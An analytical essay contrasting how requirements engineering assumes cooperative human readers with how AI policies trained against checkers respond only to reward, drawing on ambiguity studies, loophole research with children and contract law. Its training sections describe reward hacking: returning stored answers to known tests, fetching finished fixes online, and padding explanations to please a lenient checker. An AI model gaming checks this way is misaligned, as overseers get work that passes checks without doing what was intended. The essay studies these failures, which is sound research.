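# Cooperative human readers and optimizing policies as readers of natural-language specifications

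## What are a specification, a checker and a policy?

Requirements engineering is the branch of systems and software engineering that deals with what a system has to do, not how it is built. Its practitioners interview customers, watch them work, negotiate over conflicting wishes and write down the result. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the field's international standard, describes the work as mediation between an acquirer, who wants a system, and a supplier, who will deliver it. It defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions".

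A specification is a written statement of what a system or piece of work must do. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, compare it to a contract. It sets out what can be assumed about the system's surroundings and what the system must do for them in return. Developers build from it, testers check the product against it, and the parties often attach it to the actual contract, so a misreading can lead to a lawsuit as well as a faulty program. Berry and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that an error costing one unit to fix while the specification is still a draft costs about ten during coding and about two hundred after release.

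Most of this material is in ordinary language. Berry and colleagues report a University of Trento survey of businesses in which 71.8% of the documents available for requirements analysis were in common natural language and only 5.3% in a formalized one. Ordinary language is ambiguous, and the best-known definition of an unambiguous specification comes from IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Software Requirements Specifications* (1998), usually cited as IEEE 830. It defines a specification as unambiguous if and only if "every requirement stated therein has only one interpretation". An ISO/IEC/IEEE standard has since replaced IEEE 830.

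Taken literally, the definition makes ambiguity a property of the text alone. Berry and colleagues object that no text would then count as unambiguous, because someone will understand any specification differently from someone else, much as every large program has bugs. They argue that useful specifications do exist, meaning ones that enough of the people who matter understand well enough to build a system that mostly does what most of them expect. They discuss a practical test by the software engineer Alan Davis, who proposed giving a sentence to ten people and comparing their interpretations. The test can miss an ambiguity because an eleventh person may interpret the sentence differently.

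Newer definitions take the audience into account. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the professional body for systems engineers, recommends statements that can be interpreted "in only one way by all intended audiences". Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) had already gone further in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, counting a requirement as ambiguous only if a reader who knows the project and its domain can still interpret it in several ways. Under either definition, the same sentence can be ambiguous for one audience but not for another.

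*Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, by Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, distinguishes ambiguity from two defects that are easily confused with it, vagueness and missing information. A text is ambiguous when it has several distinct readings. For example, if a library system must delete a user and send a notification within a month, the deadline may cover both actions or only the second. A text is vague when it has a single meaning without a precise boundary. A demand for a fast response time is vague because no exact line separates fast from slow. Information is missing when the text leaves out something the builder needs, such as the wording of the notification.

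### The pump requirement

A short example from the engineers Parnas, Asmis and Madey, which later writers on ambiguity have taken up repeatedly, shows how much can hang on a reading that nobody discussed. A controller must switch off the pumps that fill a tank if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continuously, so the controller has to reduce four seconds of changing measurements to a single yes or no. The sentence allows at least four ways of doing so:

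- **Mean:** the average level over the past four seconds was above 100 metres.
- **Median:** the middle value of the levels over the past four seconds was above 100 metres.
- **Root mean square:** the square root of the average of the squared levels was above 100 metres.
- **Minimum:** the lowest level at any moment in the past four seconds was above 100 metres.

The software engineers took the minimum and did not notice the other three. All four quantities are equal on still water, but they differ when there are waves. Suppose the surface swings smoothly between 99 and 109 metres every two seconds. The mean and the median are then 104 metres, the root mean square is about six centimetres higher, and the minimum is 99. A controller that uses any of the first three stops the pumps, but one that uses the minimum lets them run however high the crests rise, provided that the surface dips below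 the mark at least once every four seconds.

Berry and colleagues admit that they too saw only the minimum when they first read the sentence, so it would be unfair to call this carelessness. The preceding text hadn't mentioned waves, and they add that on calm water the minimum is the easiest version to program. They also note that the standard interpretation in many other branches of engineering would be the root mean square. They call what happened unconscious disambiguation, which means that a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Kamsties and colleagues write that developers in that position honestly believe they have followed the requirements.

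A better command of English would not have helped much either. "Remains above" arguably fits the minimum best, and only someone who knows the tank can see what is wrong with that reading. Kamsties and colleagues distinguish ambiguities of this kind, which depend on knowledge of the project, from purely linguistic ones. They consider the project-dependent kind the larger problem, since a review of one requirements document found 54 of them and only 4 linguistic ones. Gervasi and colleagues point out that if neither writer nor reader notices such an ambiguity, a correct implementation is a matter of chance.

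### Training against a checker

Developers of language models now use similar sentences for a different purpose, to set tasks in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model in this role is called a policy, a rule that turns a description of a task into actions. That description is called the task statement, and it may be a single question or a page of instructions for a program. A policy is a reader only in the sense that it takes in text and produces actions.

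In each round of training, the policy receives a task statement and produces one or more rollouts. A rollout is a complete attempt at the task, which for a programming job can include opening files, running commands and editing code. A checker, which can be a program, a test suite or another model acting as judge, then examines each rollout and returns a number called the reward, often 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Finally, the training algorithm updates the policy's parameters. A common version compares each reward with the average for several rollouts of the same task, then makes the better-than-average rollouts more probable and the others less probable. Training repeats these steps over many tasks.

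*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds programming tasks from changes human developers made to public software projects. The pipeline splits each change into the repair and the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its state before the repair. The policy gets the broken project and a description of the problem, which serves as the specification. The tests become the checker once a trial run confirms that they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The description may be a poor record of what the maintainers wanted, since some of that can be found only in offline discussions or the project's conventions.

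The reward depends on the checker's verdict, not on the task statement or what its author had in mind. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) write the standard set-up as follows. Let *x* be a task and *y* a response. The checker's verdict, *r*(*x*, *y*), is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it does not. A separate quantity, *c*(*x*, *y*), is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. Training raises the average of *r*, and that objective does not include *c*. The responses with *r* = 1 form the accepted set, and those among them with *c* = 0 are its false positives. In their experiment on single-digit multiplication, Li and colleagues planted some false positives by having the checker accept certain wrong answers as well as the right product, with the same reward for each.

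The wording of the task still affects what the policy does, because it is the policy's input, and a model that has learned from much human writing starts with habits of interpretation. But the update can reinforce or weaken those habits only through differences in reward. If the checker is a language model that reads the task statement, the wording also affects the reward, but only through how the checker interprets it.

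Suppose the pump requirement is the task statement, the policy must write the controller, and a test suite runs the result on simulated tanks. The reward for each program depends on which tanks the test author included and what outcome the author expected. With the waves described earlier, the verdicts are as follows.

| Program the policy writes | Tests with still water only | Tests with waves, expecting the pumps to stop | Tests with waves, expecting the pumps to run |
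|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the mean, median or root mean square | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Uses the minimum | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Returns stored answers to the known tests | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The sentence about the pumps is the same in every column. In the first column, a dangerous controller gets as much reward as a safe one. The last column shows what might happen if the test author had made the same unconscious choice as the original engineers. A safe program would count as a failure, which is a false negative, and training would push the policy away from such programs. The bottom row contains no interpretation of the requirement.

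Two questions therefore replace the single one in IEEE 830. The Qwen Team calls them instruction clarity, whether the text expresses the intended task well enough, and instruction-test alignment, whether the tests faithfully implement the text. A task can fail on either one alone. The defects the team describes include instructions of only a few words, instructions that refer to private chat discussions, and tests that require a typing error as the correct output. The team built an automatic judge to find such tasks and compared its results with human annotations. Alignment was harder to assess than clarity. The version of the judge that did best on alignment had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here on a scale to 100) of about 81 for alignment and about 91 for clarity. Judging clarity mostly takes a careful reading of the instruction, whereas judging alignment also requires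 working out what the tests check.

Reward hacking is earning reward from the checker without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Writers define it differently. Li and colleagues use the term for optimizing towards what the verifier accepts instead of the intended task, while the Qwen Team treats it as a special kind of false positive that the policy actively brings about, for instance by fetching the finished repair from the internet. Whether a minimum-based controller that passes still-water tests is a hack or an honest misreading therefore depends partly on the definition. The checker gives the same reward in both cases, so its verdict cannot be used to distinguish them.

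*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adopts a stricter definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training against a checker.) Under this definition, which applies to a stretch of training rather than a single attempt, reward hacking occurs between two moments if the acceptance rate rises while the correctness rate falls. In one of the experiment's three conditions, both rates rose throughout, so by this definition the run showed no reward hacking, even though the model produced hacks from the start.

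The fall in correctness is hard to observe outside simple domains because the checker is often the only measure available. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with a computable right answer. Their model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that determined the result. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. They then trained the model against deliberately flawed checkers and used the exact score only to monitor correctness.

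One of these checkers rewarded an explanation if the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, it was giving the model 0.940 out of 1, while the true score had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add irrelevant features, and a typical late explanation cited eight when only three determined the decision. In two runs from the same starting point with the exact score as reward, the true score rose to 0.838 and 0.905, so the decline came from the checker and not from training itself. All ten replications showed a loss in true score, though its size varied, and the experiments covered only small models on a single kind of task.

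Another checker in the same study tested only whether the explanation named the right decision. Soon every rollout did, so all of them earned the same reward, and the algorithm had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The explanations still differed in quality, but the checker did not measure those differences, so training could not use them.

Requirements engineers developed their methods for readers like the people who programmed the pump controller. Such readers mostly try to build what the author meant, can ask about it, share much of the author's background and read a modest number of documents. The programmers' error was dangerous, but nothing rewarded them for it, and a remark about waves would probably have corrected it. A policy can receive the same sentence thousands of times, and after each batch of attempts the update makes whatever the checker accepted more likely.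 What changes when the reader is a policy instead of a person?

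## What does requirements engineering assume about its reader?

Most advice on writing requirements is about sentences, and little of it is about the people who will read them. Authors still reveal their assumptions about the reader through the problems they leave out, the remedies they recommend and the conditions they mention in passing. They say fairly openly that they count on the reader having a chance to ask questions, a shared background and a manageable amount of text, but they mostly take the reader's good faith for granted.

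### Good faith

*Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, gives the best-known account of how listeners get from a speaker's words to the speaker's meaning. Grice proposed that people in conversation normally observe a cooperative principle, contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. They try to give enough information but not too much, say what they believe to be true, keep to the point and express themselves clearly. Listeners rely on this to fill in what the speaker left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver assumes the garage is open, although the passer-by has not said so, because the remark would be useless if it were closed. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature.

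Readers of requirements draw such conclusions all the time. *Requirements Engineering I*, a university course (Glinz, 2019), uses the example of a ski resort where skiers reach the lifts through turnstiles. One requirement is that whenever a turnstile senses a valid access card, it unlocks for one turn. A turnstile that also unlocks for an expired card does not strictly violate this requirement, which covers only valid cards. A sensible developer would not build one, because the word "valid" would then be pointless.

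Berry and colleagues leave implicature out of their handbook on the grounds that it does not concern contracts and requirements documents. The turnstile suggests another explanation, which is that human readers draw these inferences so dependably that a guide to ambiguity does not need to discuss them.

They also exclude ambiguity that an author creates deliberately to mislead someone, and the constructive ambiguity of a peace agreement between old enemies. They do quote the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, who observed that deliberate ambiguity can settle conflicts diplomatically and is rather common in large government projects. Both exclusions concern authors. The readers in their opening examples are all honest. Two programmers write code that has to fit together but start from different assumptions, or two parties to a contract perform it in conflicting ways, and each is confident that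 they followed the text.

Don Gause's list of the most important sources of requirements failure, which Berry and colleagues reproduce, is similar. It contains badly managed conflict, the lack of a clear statement of the design problem, too much unrecognized disambiguation, confusion about who is responsible for what, and too little awareness of risk. "Conflict" could include opposing interests, but the list has no entry for a reader who understands the author and uses the wording against them.

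Grice's principle explains how a reader works out what the author meant, but that is only part of good faith. A supplier can understand a customer perfectly and still deliver the cheapest thing the words allow. Requirements engineers assume a cooperative reader who looks for the intended meaning and then tries to carry it out.

The *Foundation Level Handbook* (Glinz, van Loenhoud and colleagues, 2022), the companion text to a professional certificate, acknowledges that trust can fail. It lists "informed (not blind!) mutual trust" among the conditions that help people reach a shared understanding, and mutual distrust between customer and supplier among the obstacles, along with geographic distance and high staff turnover. When conditions are unfavourable, it recommends writing more down and validating it explicitly, which means comparing the requirements, and eventually the finished system,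 with what the stakeholders want and need. The final judgement therefore stays with people who can recognize a result they did not want, even if it matches the document.

### A way to ask the author

Berry and colleagues warn that ambiguity does more harm when nobody can question the author. The people who wrote a software specification often move on to other projects before the developers need them, and a will's author is, in Berry and colleagues' phrase, "eternally unavailable". The warning makes sense only if readers who have a doubt normally ask and get an answer.

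In practice, readers often have trouble getting clarification from the writer. Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, contrasts written requirements with conversation, where a listener can ask for clarification on the spot. Someone reading a document may have only indirect access to the writer, or none. Getting a reply can take several attempts, and the reply may be ambiguous too.

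Fricker, Gorschek and colleagues (2010), in *Handshaking with Implementation Proposals*, object to the traditional arrangement in which one side hands over a specification and the other silently accepts it. In their alternative, the development team answers the requirements with a proposal for implementing them, and the two sides negotiate until they agree. They found this process effective in overcoming the misunderstandings that a one-way hand-off causes.

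A proposal or prototype can expose a misreading that the developer never suspected, because it shows the developer's reading to somebody who can see that it is wrong. Questions are less useful here, because readers ask about a sentence only after noticing that it is unclear, and unconscious disambiguation keeps them from noticing. The developers of the pump controller had no question to ask. Glinz and colleagues recommend several techniques that work in the same way as a proposal, such as giving examples of expected outcomes or estimating what a requirement will cost to implement. If the estimate is ten times what the customer had imagined, the customer and the developer are probably thinking of different things. The most important precaution Glinz and colleagues give against a false sense of agreement is a process with short feedback loops, so that a wrong reading is caught before it becomes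 expensive.

Some writers leave ambiguities in the text because they trust that readers can ask about them. Mullery, whose view Berry and colleagues summarize, argues that some ambiguity has to be acceptable well into design and implementation, because requirements keep changing and the work of removing every ambiguity would have to be repeated after each change. This policy is reasonable as long as somebody remains available to settle the open points, but it would be reckless for a document whose readers can never ask.

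### Shared background

Philosophers of language call the information that all participants in a conversation can rely on their common ground. The simplest model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* is a container of information equally available to everyone. More formally, the common ground is the set of possible worlds that fit everything the participants have agreed on. If two people agree that it will not rain today but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim, it is dry in every world in the set but warm enough in only some. An ambiguous sentence causes no trouble if only one of its readings makes sense in those worlds.

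Glinz applies a related idea to software projects, using a scheme from earlier work with Samuel Fricker. People can reach a shared understanding explicitly, through written requirements, or implicitly, through shared knowledge of needs and context. Either way, they may wrongly believe that their understanding is shared. The table below illustrates the four combinations with two examples from the ski resort, a discount ticket for hotel guests and the word "skier".

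| | The parties understand it alike | The parties understand it differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Written down** | The resort and the developers agree that the ticket is valid on every day of the guest's stay. | Both sides approved the rule, but only one of them counts the day of departure. |
| **Not written down** | Everyone assumes that "skier" includes snowboarders. | The resort expects small children to use the lifts, and the developers have only adults in mind. |

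Glinz adds another category, "dark" information, which is relevant to the project but which nobody has noticed, so agreement cannot help with it.

The scheme starts from the observation that nobody can specify everything explicitly, and that people may misunderstand even what the document does specify. Glinz therefore recommends specifying explicitly as far as necessary and relying on implicit shared understanding as far as possible. A specification is thus deliberately incomplete wherever its author trusts the reader to know the rest. Glinz and colleagues name several things that make this reliance safer, including domain knowledge, domain-specific standards, earlier successful collaboration, existing systems that everyone knows, and a shared culture.

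The relevant background includes language habits. Berry and colleagues discuss the sentence "I only saw one movie today". Under the strict rule that "only" goes directly before the word it modifies, the sentence means that the speaker saw the movie but didn't hear it, perhaps on a flight without headphones. Most people take it to mean that the speaker saw just one movie. Two people understand each other if they both follow the strict rule or both ignore it, but misunderstanding is likely if only one of them follows it. Whether the writer and reader share the same convention therefore matters more than whether the sentence is correct.

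In *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (2006), Chantree and colleagues made this dependence on readers part of a definition. They asked groups of people to interpret ambiguous sentences from requirements documents, and called an ambiguity innocuous if the readers interpreted it the same way and nocuous if they interpreted it differently, with a threshold for how much disagreement to tolerate. The distinction explains why unconscious disambiguation usually does no harm, despite the warnings about it. People who share a background tend to settle on the same reading. Ribeiro argues that one reading of an ambiguous sentence is often much more salient than the others in context, and that it is usually the one the writer intended.

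However, this definition measures only whether readers agree with one another, and they can all agree on a reading the author did not intend. The pump requirement might well count as innocuous by this test, since the original engineers and the ambiguity handbook's authors all saw only the minimum water level. For such a sentence, agreement among readers who all lack the same knowledge is a bad sign, because no dispute will ever reveal the problem.

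### An amount of text that people can read

The methods for finding ambiguity depend on people who read slowly. In a case study by de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, a panel needed two and a half days to write down interpretations of 102 of a document's 279 requirements, and another half day to compare them. The researchers settled on a sample of about 100 after the first day of reviewing showed them how much was feasible. In a separate trial, rewriting five requirements to remove ambiguities took about half a day, not including checking the new wording with the customer. At that rate, rewriting the whole document would have taken about 28 working days.

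Ribeiro faced the same limit with three specifications. Looking for every kind of ambiguity would have produced far too many cases, so she searched only for a few kinds that people tend to overlook, and had the chief requirements engineers review only the cases likely to have the greatest impact. Automatic tools can reduce the work, but those whose recall she reports found 63% to 86% of the ambiguities. She concludes that people would still have to inspect the text for a medical or banking system, where one missed case could be serious.

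Careful reading takes time and effort, so requirements engineers do it selectively. Glinz defines the value of an explicit specification as the reduction in the risk of building the wrong system, minus the cost of writing, reading and maintaining the text. A team should therefore focus on requirements that matter to important stakeholders and would do great damage if they went wrong. Someone has to know the document well enough to identify those requirements.

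A development team also settles what a sentence means only once, or perhaps a few times as different people work on it, and then builds on the result. A far-fetched reading that would occur to one person in a thousand will probably never occur to anyone on the project. Because the readers are few and can correct one another, the typical reading is the one that matters. Berry and colleagues can therefore propose a relaxed standard, under which a specification is useful if most of the people who build, order and use the software understand it well.

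### How ambiguity fared with such readers

If ambiguity were as dangerous as the handbooks suggest, a badly written requirements document should cause many defects. De Bruijn and Dekkers looked for such defects in a failed project they call Project X, a complex data-processing system. About 80 people worked on it, and it took more than 40,000 hours, against an original estimate of 10,000. It was cancelled in May 2009 after an independent test team found over 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

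The document was certainly ambiguous. The panel's two requirements engineers and one software engineer were experienced professionals who knew nothing about Project X but had domain knowledge similar to its developers'. For each requirement, they individually wrote down the interpretation that seemed to fit best. When they compared notes, they had to support every supposed difference with an argument or an example. All three agreed on 36 of the 102 requirements. They had two interpretations for 41 and three for the remaining 25, about a quarter of the sample.

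The damage was much harder to find. Of the test team's most serious issues, 109 related to the requirements, and de Bruijn and Dekkers analysed 40 of them. They chose five because those looked like probable cases of ambiguity, and drew the other 35 at random. They attributed an issue to ambiguity only if it met four conditions:

- The program satisfied the requirement.
- The testers rejected it because they had a different but equally valid interpretation.
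- The testers were not objecting to a design choice that the requirement left to the contractor.
- Clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement.

One issue out of 40 met all four. The requirement called for batch processing "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers found it too slow. An engineer spent about 550 hours making it faster, roughly 2% of the budget overrun. Under the stricter terminology that separates ambiguity from vagueness, even this requirement was vague rather than ambiguous.

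De Bruijn and Dekkers were surprised, and they attribute the result partly to the contractor's early concern that the requirements were unclear. The project spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer to clarify them. De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that a visibly poor document prompts people to ask questions, while a polished one may give them false confidence. The workshops probably don't fully explain the result, because the test team had little contact with the developers and worked from the original document, yet the two groups' interpretations rarely conflicted in the issues examined. A shared professional background probably also helped them interpret the requirements similarly.

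Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, studied a successful project that, according to Ribeiro's summary, had 205 requirements and was continually tested. They traced three of 100 randomly sampled defects to ambiguity, and all three were apparently cheap to repair. Co-author Daniel Berry had spent years warning about ambiguity. He was the first author of the ambiguity handbook and also supervised Ribeiro's thesis.

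Ribeiro objects to both studies because random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Most ambiguities may do little harm and a few may be ruinous, and a sample can easily miss the ruinous ones. For Project X, De Bruijn and Dekkers drew their 35 random issues from the 104 that remained after they had picked out the five likely cases. If exactly one of the 104 had been a ruinous misreading that nobody recognized, the sample would have had a 69/104 chance of missing it, or about two in three. Reading through all the serious issues beforehand offered some protection, but only against ambiguities that were easy to recognize.

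Ribeiro read three complete specifications, looking for what she calls persistent ambiguity, which survives repeated inspections because people are unaware of it. It often depends on small words. In an example from television, a text message asks a guest to bring cupcakes if she is coming to the party and adds that "if not" it is no problem. The guest cannot tell whether she may stay away or may come without cupcakes. Ribeiro searched for such conditions, as well as modifiers like "only" and "also", pronouns with several possible referents, omitted words and plurals. She then asked the chief requirements engineer of each project whether people had interpreted the most worrying cases differently, and with what consequences.

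The projects averaged one persistent ambiguity per 15.38 pages, ranging from one in 3.33 pages to one in 56. None of the cases that the chief engineers reviewed had caused expensive damage, apparently because the engineers had unknowingly interpreted each one the same way. Ribeiro concludes that the cheapest course for these three projects would have been not to look for persistent ambiguity. She still thinks the search could be worthwhile elsewhere, since these teams had missed the ambiguities and escaped harm only because their first interpretations happened to match.

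Her method reduces the sampling problem but does not eliminate it. Three projects is a small sample if cases with serious consequences are rare. The evidence about consequences comes from one senior person per project, who was looking back and could not report misreadings they had never noticed.

None of these studies shows that misunderstandings generally do little harm. In *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering*, Werner, Li and colleagues examined rework at three small companies that release software rapidly. They identified 348 recent tasks as rework and had time to discuss 174 with the companies, which confirmed that 41 were due to a lack of shared understanding of non-functional requirements, which concern qualities such as security, performance or ease of use. The participants considered 78% of these cases avoidable. A fast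 pace of change contributed to 33 of the 41, and a lack of domain knowledge to 29.

Most of the developers at these companies worked in the same place as their colleagues and could have asked questions, and nothing in the study suggests bad faith. But in many cases they were in a hurry, or did not know enough about the business to realize there was something to ask. The study counts gaps in understanding of every kind, including ones that had little to do with wording, so its figures are not comparable with the one issue in 40 from Project X. It does show that a lot of trouble can remain when shared background is missing, even if the other conditions are broadly in place.

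### A measurement of text and reader together

Project X's own data are the best argument against reading the study as evidence that ambiguous wording is harmless. De Bruijn and Dekkers gave the same 102 requirements to several kinds of reader. Alpino, a program that analyses Dutch grammar but has no information about data-processing systems, found more than one grammatical structure for 94 of them and could not process another seven. It produced an average of 33 structures per requirement, even with the count capped at 50. Two software engineers using a checklist of ambiguity types marked about four-fifths of the requirements as ambiguous. The panel, whose members wrote down what they took each requirement to mean, disagreed about 66.

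All these tests used the same wording, but they differed in how much knowledge the reader brought to it and what the researchers counted as a difference. Many of Alpino's structures have the same meaning, and people discard most of the others without noticing. In 27 cases, both Alpino and the checklist flagged a requirement on which all three panel members agreed. Some of these requirements contained vague technical terms that the panel members understood identically, which de Bruijn and Dekkers attribute to their identical background in information technology. A panel with a different background, such as accounting, might not have agreed on what those terms meant.

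Readers can also interpret a requirement differently even when its text is unambiguous. Panel members reported different interpretations of ten requirements in which reviewers using the checklist had found no ambiguity. The researchers examined five of these and found that the reviewers had overlooked an ambiguity in three. In another, one panel member had simplified the requirement and left out important details, so the difference came from the reader alone.

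An earlier definition of an unambiguous requirement, which Berry and colleagues quote from Harwell and co-authors, says only that different users "with similar backgrounds" should interpret the requirement the same way. Harwell and co-authors thought that one could test for clumsy grammar independently of any reader, but could measure ambiguity from missing detail only with a set of users, because it depends on what those users automatically assume.

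The same holds for the defect figures, though more steps are involved. For an ambiguous sentence to cause a costly error, a developer must read it in a way the author did not intend, the mistake must get past the workshops, prototypes, reviews and tests, and the difference between the two readings must matter to someone. Shared background makes the misreading less likely, and a clarification channel makes it less likely to go unnoticed. The figures of one in 40 and three in 100 reflect what remained after all of this. None of the studies compared a project with a similar one that lacked the workshops or the shared background, so nobody can tell from them how much each contributed. De Bruijn and Dekkers expect ambiguous requirements to do more damage in projects where organizational or political obstacles hinder communication.

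The role of good faith in Project X is easy to miss because it affected how the researchers classified the issues. They attributed 27 of the 40 to incorrect implementation because the contractor had acknowledged the behaviour as undesirable. When they examined 13 of these more closely, they found no corresponding requirement for nine. The testers had asked for something the document did not mention, and the contractor had thought the request reasonable and accepted it as a bug without much discussion. A contractor who wanted to do only what the document required could have refused all nine.

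## When do people exploit ambiguous wording?

The contractor on Project X could have used the document's wording against the customer but did not. Other readers do exploit loopholes, which are readings that fit the words, serve the reader and defeat the author's evident purpose. In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) describe a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back, and who returns to find all the toys heaped on the bed.

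### Who uses loopholes, and what it costs them

Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents first read a definition of a loophole and then distinguished loopholes from plain disobedience in short stories, which more than 90% did correctly. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. One child, for example, was asked to do "some reading" and read a single sentence. Among children who had stopped, the habit typically began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight and tapered off around nine or ten. Children in this phase found a loophole every few days to every few weeks.

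These figures depend on parents' memories and their guesses about motive. Some parents dated the first loophole to age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think those children were more likely genuinely confused. Parents also could not report loopholes they had not noticed, so the decline after age nine may partly reflect better concealment. Bridgers and colleagues offer another explanation, that older children can no longer plausibly claim to have misunderstood.

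*Learning Loopholes*, the same group's later set of four studies with 733 participants, also tested children directly. Children aged five to ten expected other children to use loopholes more often when their goals conflicted with the speaker's. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* describes other experiments in the set. In one, with 108 children, four-year-olds thought a loophole would cause as much trouble as ignoring the parent, while those aged five to eight thought it would cause less. In another, with 140 children, they could reliably invent loopholes on demand by age eight.

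Adults also expect a child to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing. Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to rate how much trouble a child would get into, on a scale from 0 to 3. Loopholes scored about 0.65 points lower than open disobedience, and the adults expected parents to find them funnier. In a pilot with 20 children, one explained that the girl in the story was doing "what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

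*Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) extended the question to dealings between adults. It gave 360 people short stories in which someone receives a request and complies, refuses or finds a loophole. Half of the participants read neutral stories. In one, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces them in the living room. On a scale from 0 to 10, people expected such loopholes to cause about 4.3 points more trouble than compliance, but 1.1 points less than refusal. The other half read stories involving a moral wrong. In one, a friend tells Finn to put back a package he took from a neighbour's porch, and he does, but takes a different one. In these stories, the gap between loophole and refusal shrank to 0.25 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

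In a second experiment, 150 people chose whether a loophole or a refusal would cause more trouble. According to the fitted model, they picked the loophole about 15% of the time in neutral stories and 32% in moral ones. Loopholes therefore lost much of their advantage in moral stories, but people still usually expected refusal to cause more trouble. A later version of *Skirting the Sacred* added an experiment with 453 people on blame, permissibility and offence, and moral context again made a difference.

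These results suggest that a loophole is worth using when the reader gains more from it than they lose from the expected penalty, and when that penalty is smaller than the one for refusing. Refusing usually brings the larger penalty when the reader answers to someone of equal or greater power, such as a parent, a housemate or a boss. Parece and colleagues wrote all their stories about such relationships. Bridgers and colleagues mention workers and soldiers who could not stand to obey but could not risk disobeying. A supplier who depends on a customer is in a similar position.

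The experiments mostly measured what people expect to happen to someone who uses a loophole, and none observed engineers at work. They do show that cooperation is conditional. A reader who has nothing to gain from an unintended reading has no reason to look for it. Most developers are probably in that position with most requirements, but a supplier on a fixed-price contract often has something to gain.

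### Four steps to a loophole

Deliberate exploitation is harder than cooperation because the reader has to understand the author first. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, list four things it requires, which they credit to later work by Bridgers and colleagues. The girl with the toys illustrates each of them:

1. **Her own goal.** She wants to keep the toys within reach.
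2. **The other person's goal.** She infers that her mother wants the toys put away.
3. **The conflict.** She recognizes that she cannot satisfy both.
4. **The ambiguity.** She notices that a bed is not a floor.

If the second step fails, the reader misunderstands the text. A reader with no conflicting goal may notice the ambiguity and still do what the author meant. The people who programmed the pump controller had no conflicting goal and didn't see a second reading, so their mistake was honest, even though a saboteur might have written the same program.

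Bridgers and colleagues also sketch a model of how people might search for loopholes. The listener first infers the intended meaning, much as in Grice's account, and plans how to act on it. If the plan turns out badly for the listener, they search through other possible meanings, weighing them by usefulness as well as plausibility. Bridgers and colleagues had not yet tested this model. If it is right, people look for loopholes mainly when the intended reading would leave them worse off, and they still have that reading available throughout the search.

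Training against a checker can produce the same conduct without any of the four steps, since the reward does not depend on whether the policy represents the author's goal. Bridgers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the machines of the time did not misunderstand on purpose, any more than a collapsing bridge is lazy. Current language models are a harder case because they can often state what a user wants, and researchers have tested whether they still exploit a text when they can.

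### How the law deals with an uncooperative reader

Lawyers have long written for readers who may be hostile. In *The Path of the Law*, a lecture from 1897, the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man tries to predict what the courts will do to him. He does not care whether an act is right or what the legislators hoped to achieve. Holmes used the bad man to distinguish legal duties from moral ones and did not recommend him as a model.

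The bad man is probably the closest human counterpart to an optimizing policy, since both respond to the verdict rather than to the purpose behind the text. But if he expects a judge to consider what a statute was for, he has to consider it too, because an ingenious reading won't help him if the court rejects it.

Contract law also has rules aimed at parties who use the wording against each other. American law implies a duty of good faith and fair dealing in the performance of every contract, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, lists evading the spirit of the bargain as a form of bad faith. English courts have been more reluctant to recognize such a general duty. Where the duty exists, a customer can enforce the good faith that requirements engineers take for granted.

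Under another rule, courts read a doubtful term against the party that drafted it. Policyholders often benefit because insurers write the policies. The rule gives drafters a reason to write clearly, and it limits exploitation by the other party because it applies only to a choice among reasonable meanings. Under the *Restatement*, if one party knew what the other meant, and the other was unaware of any different meaning, the unaware party's meaning prevails. A deliberate exploiter can therefore lose because they knew what the author wanted, which is the second of the four steps.

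In training, the author of an ambiguous task statement bears the consequences, much as an insurer does for ambiguous wording in a contract, but without the insurer's safeguards. Unless the checker happens to measure it, training doesn't test whether the model's reading was reasonable or whether the model had identified the intended meaning.

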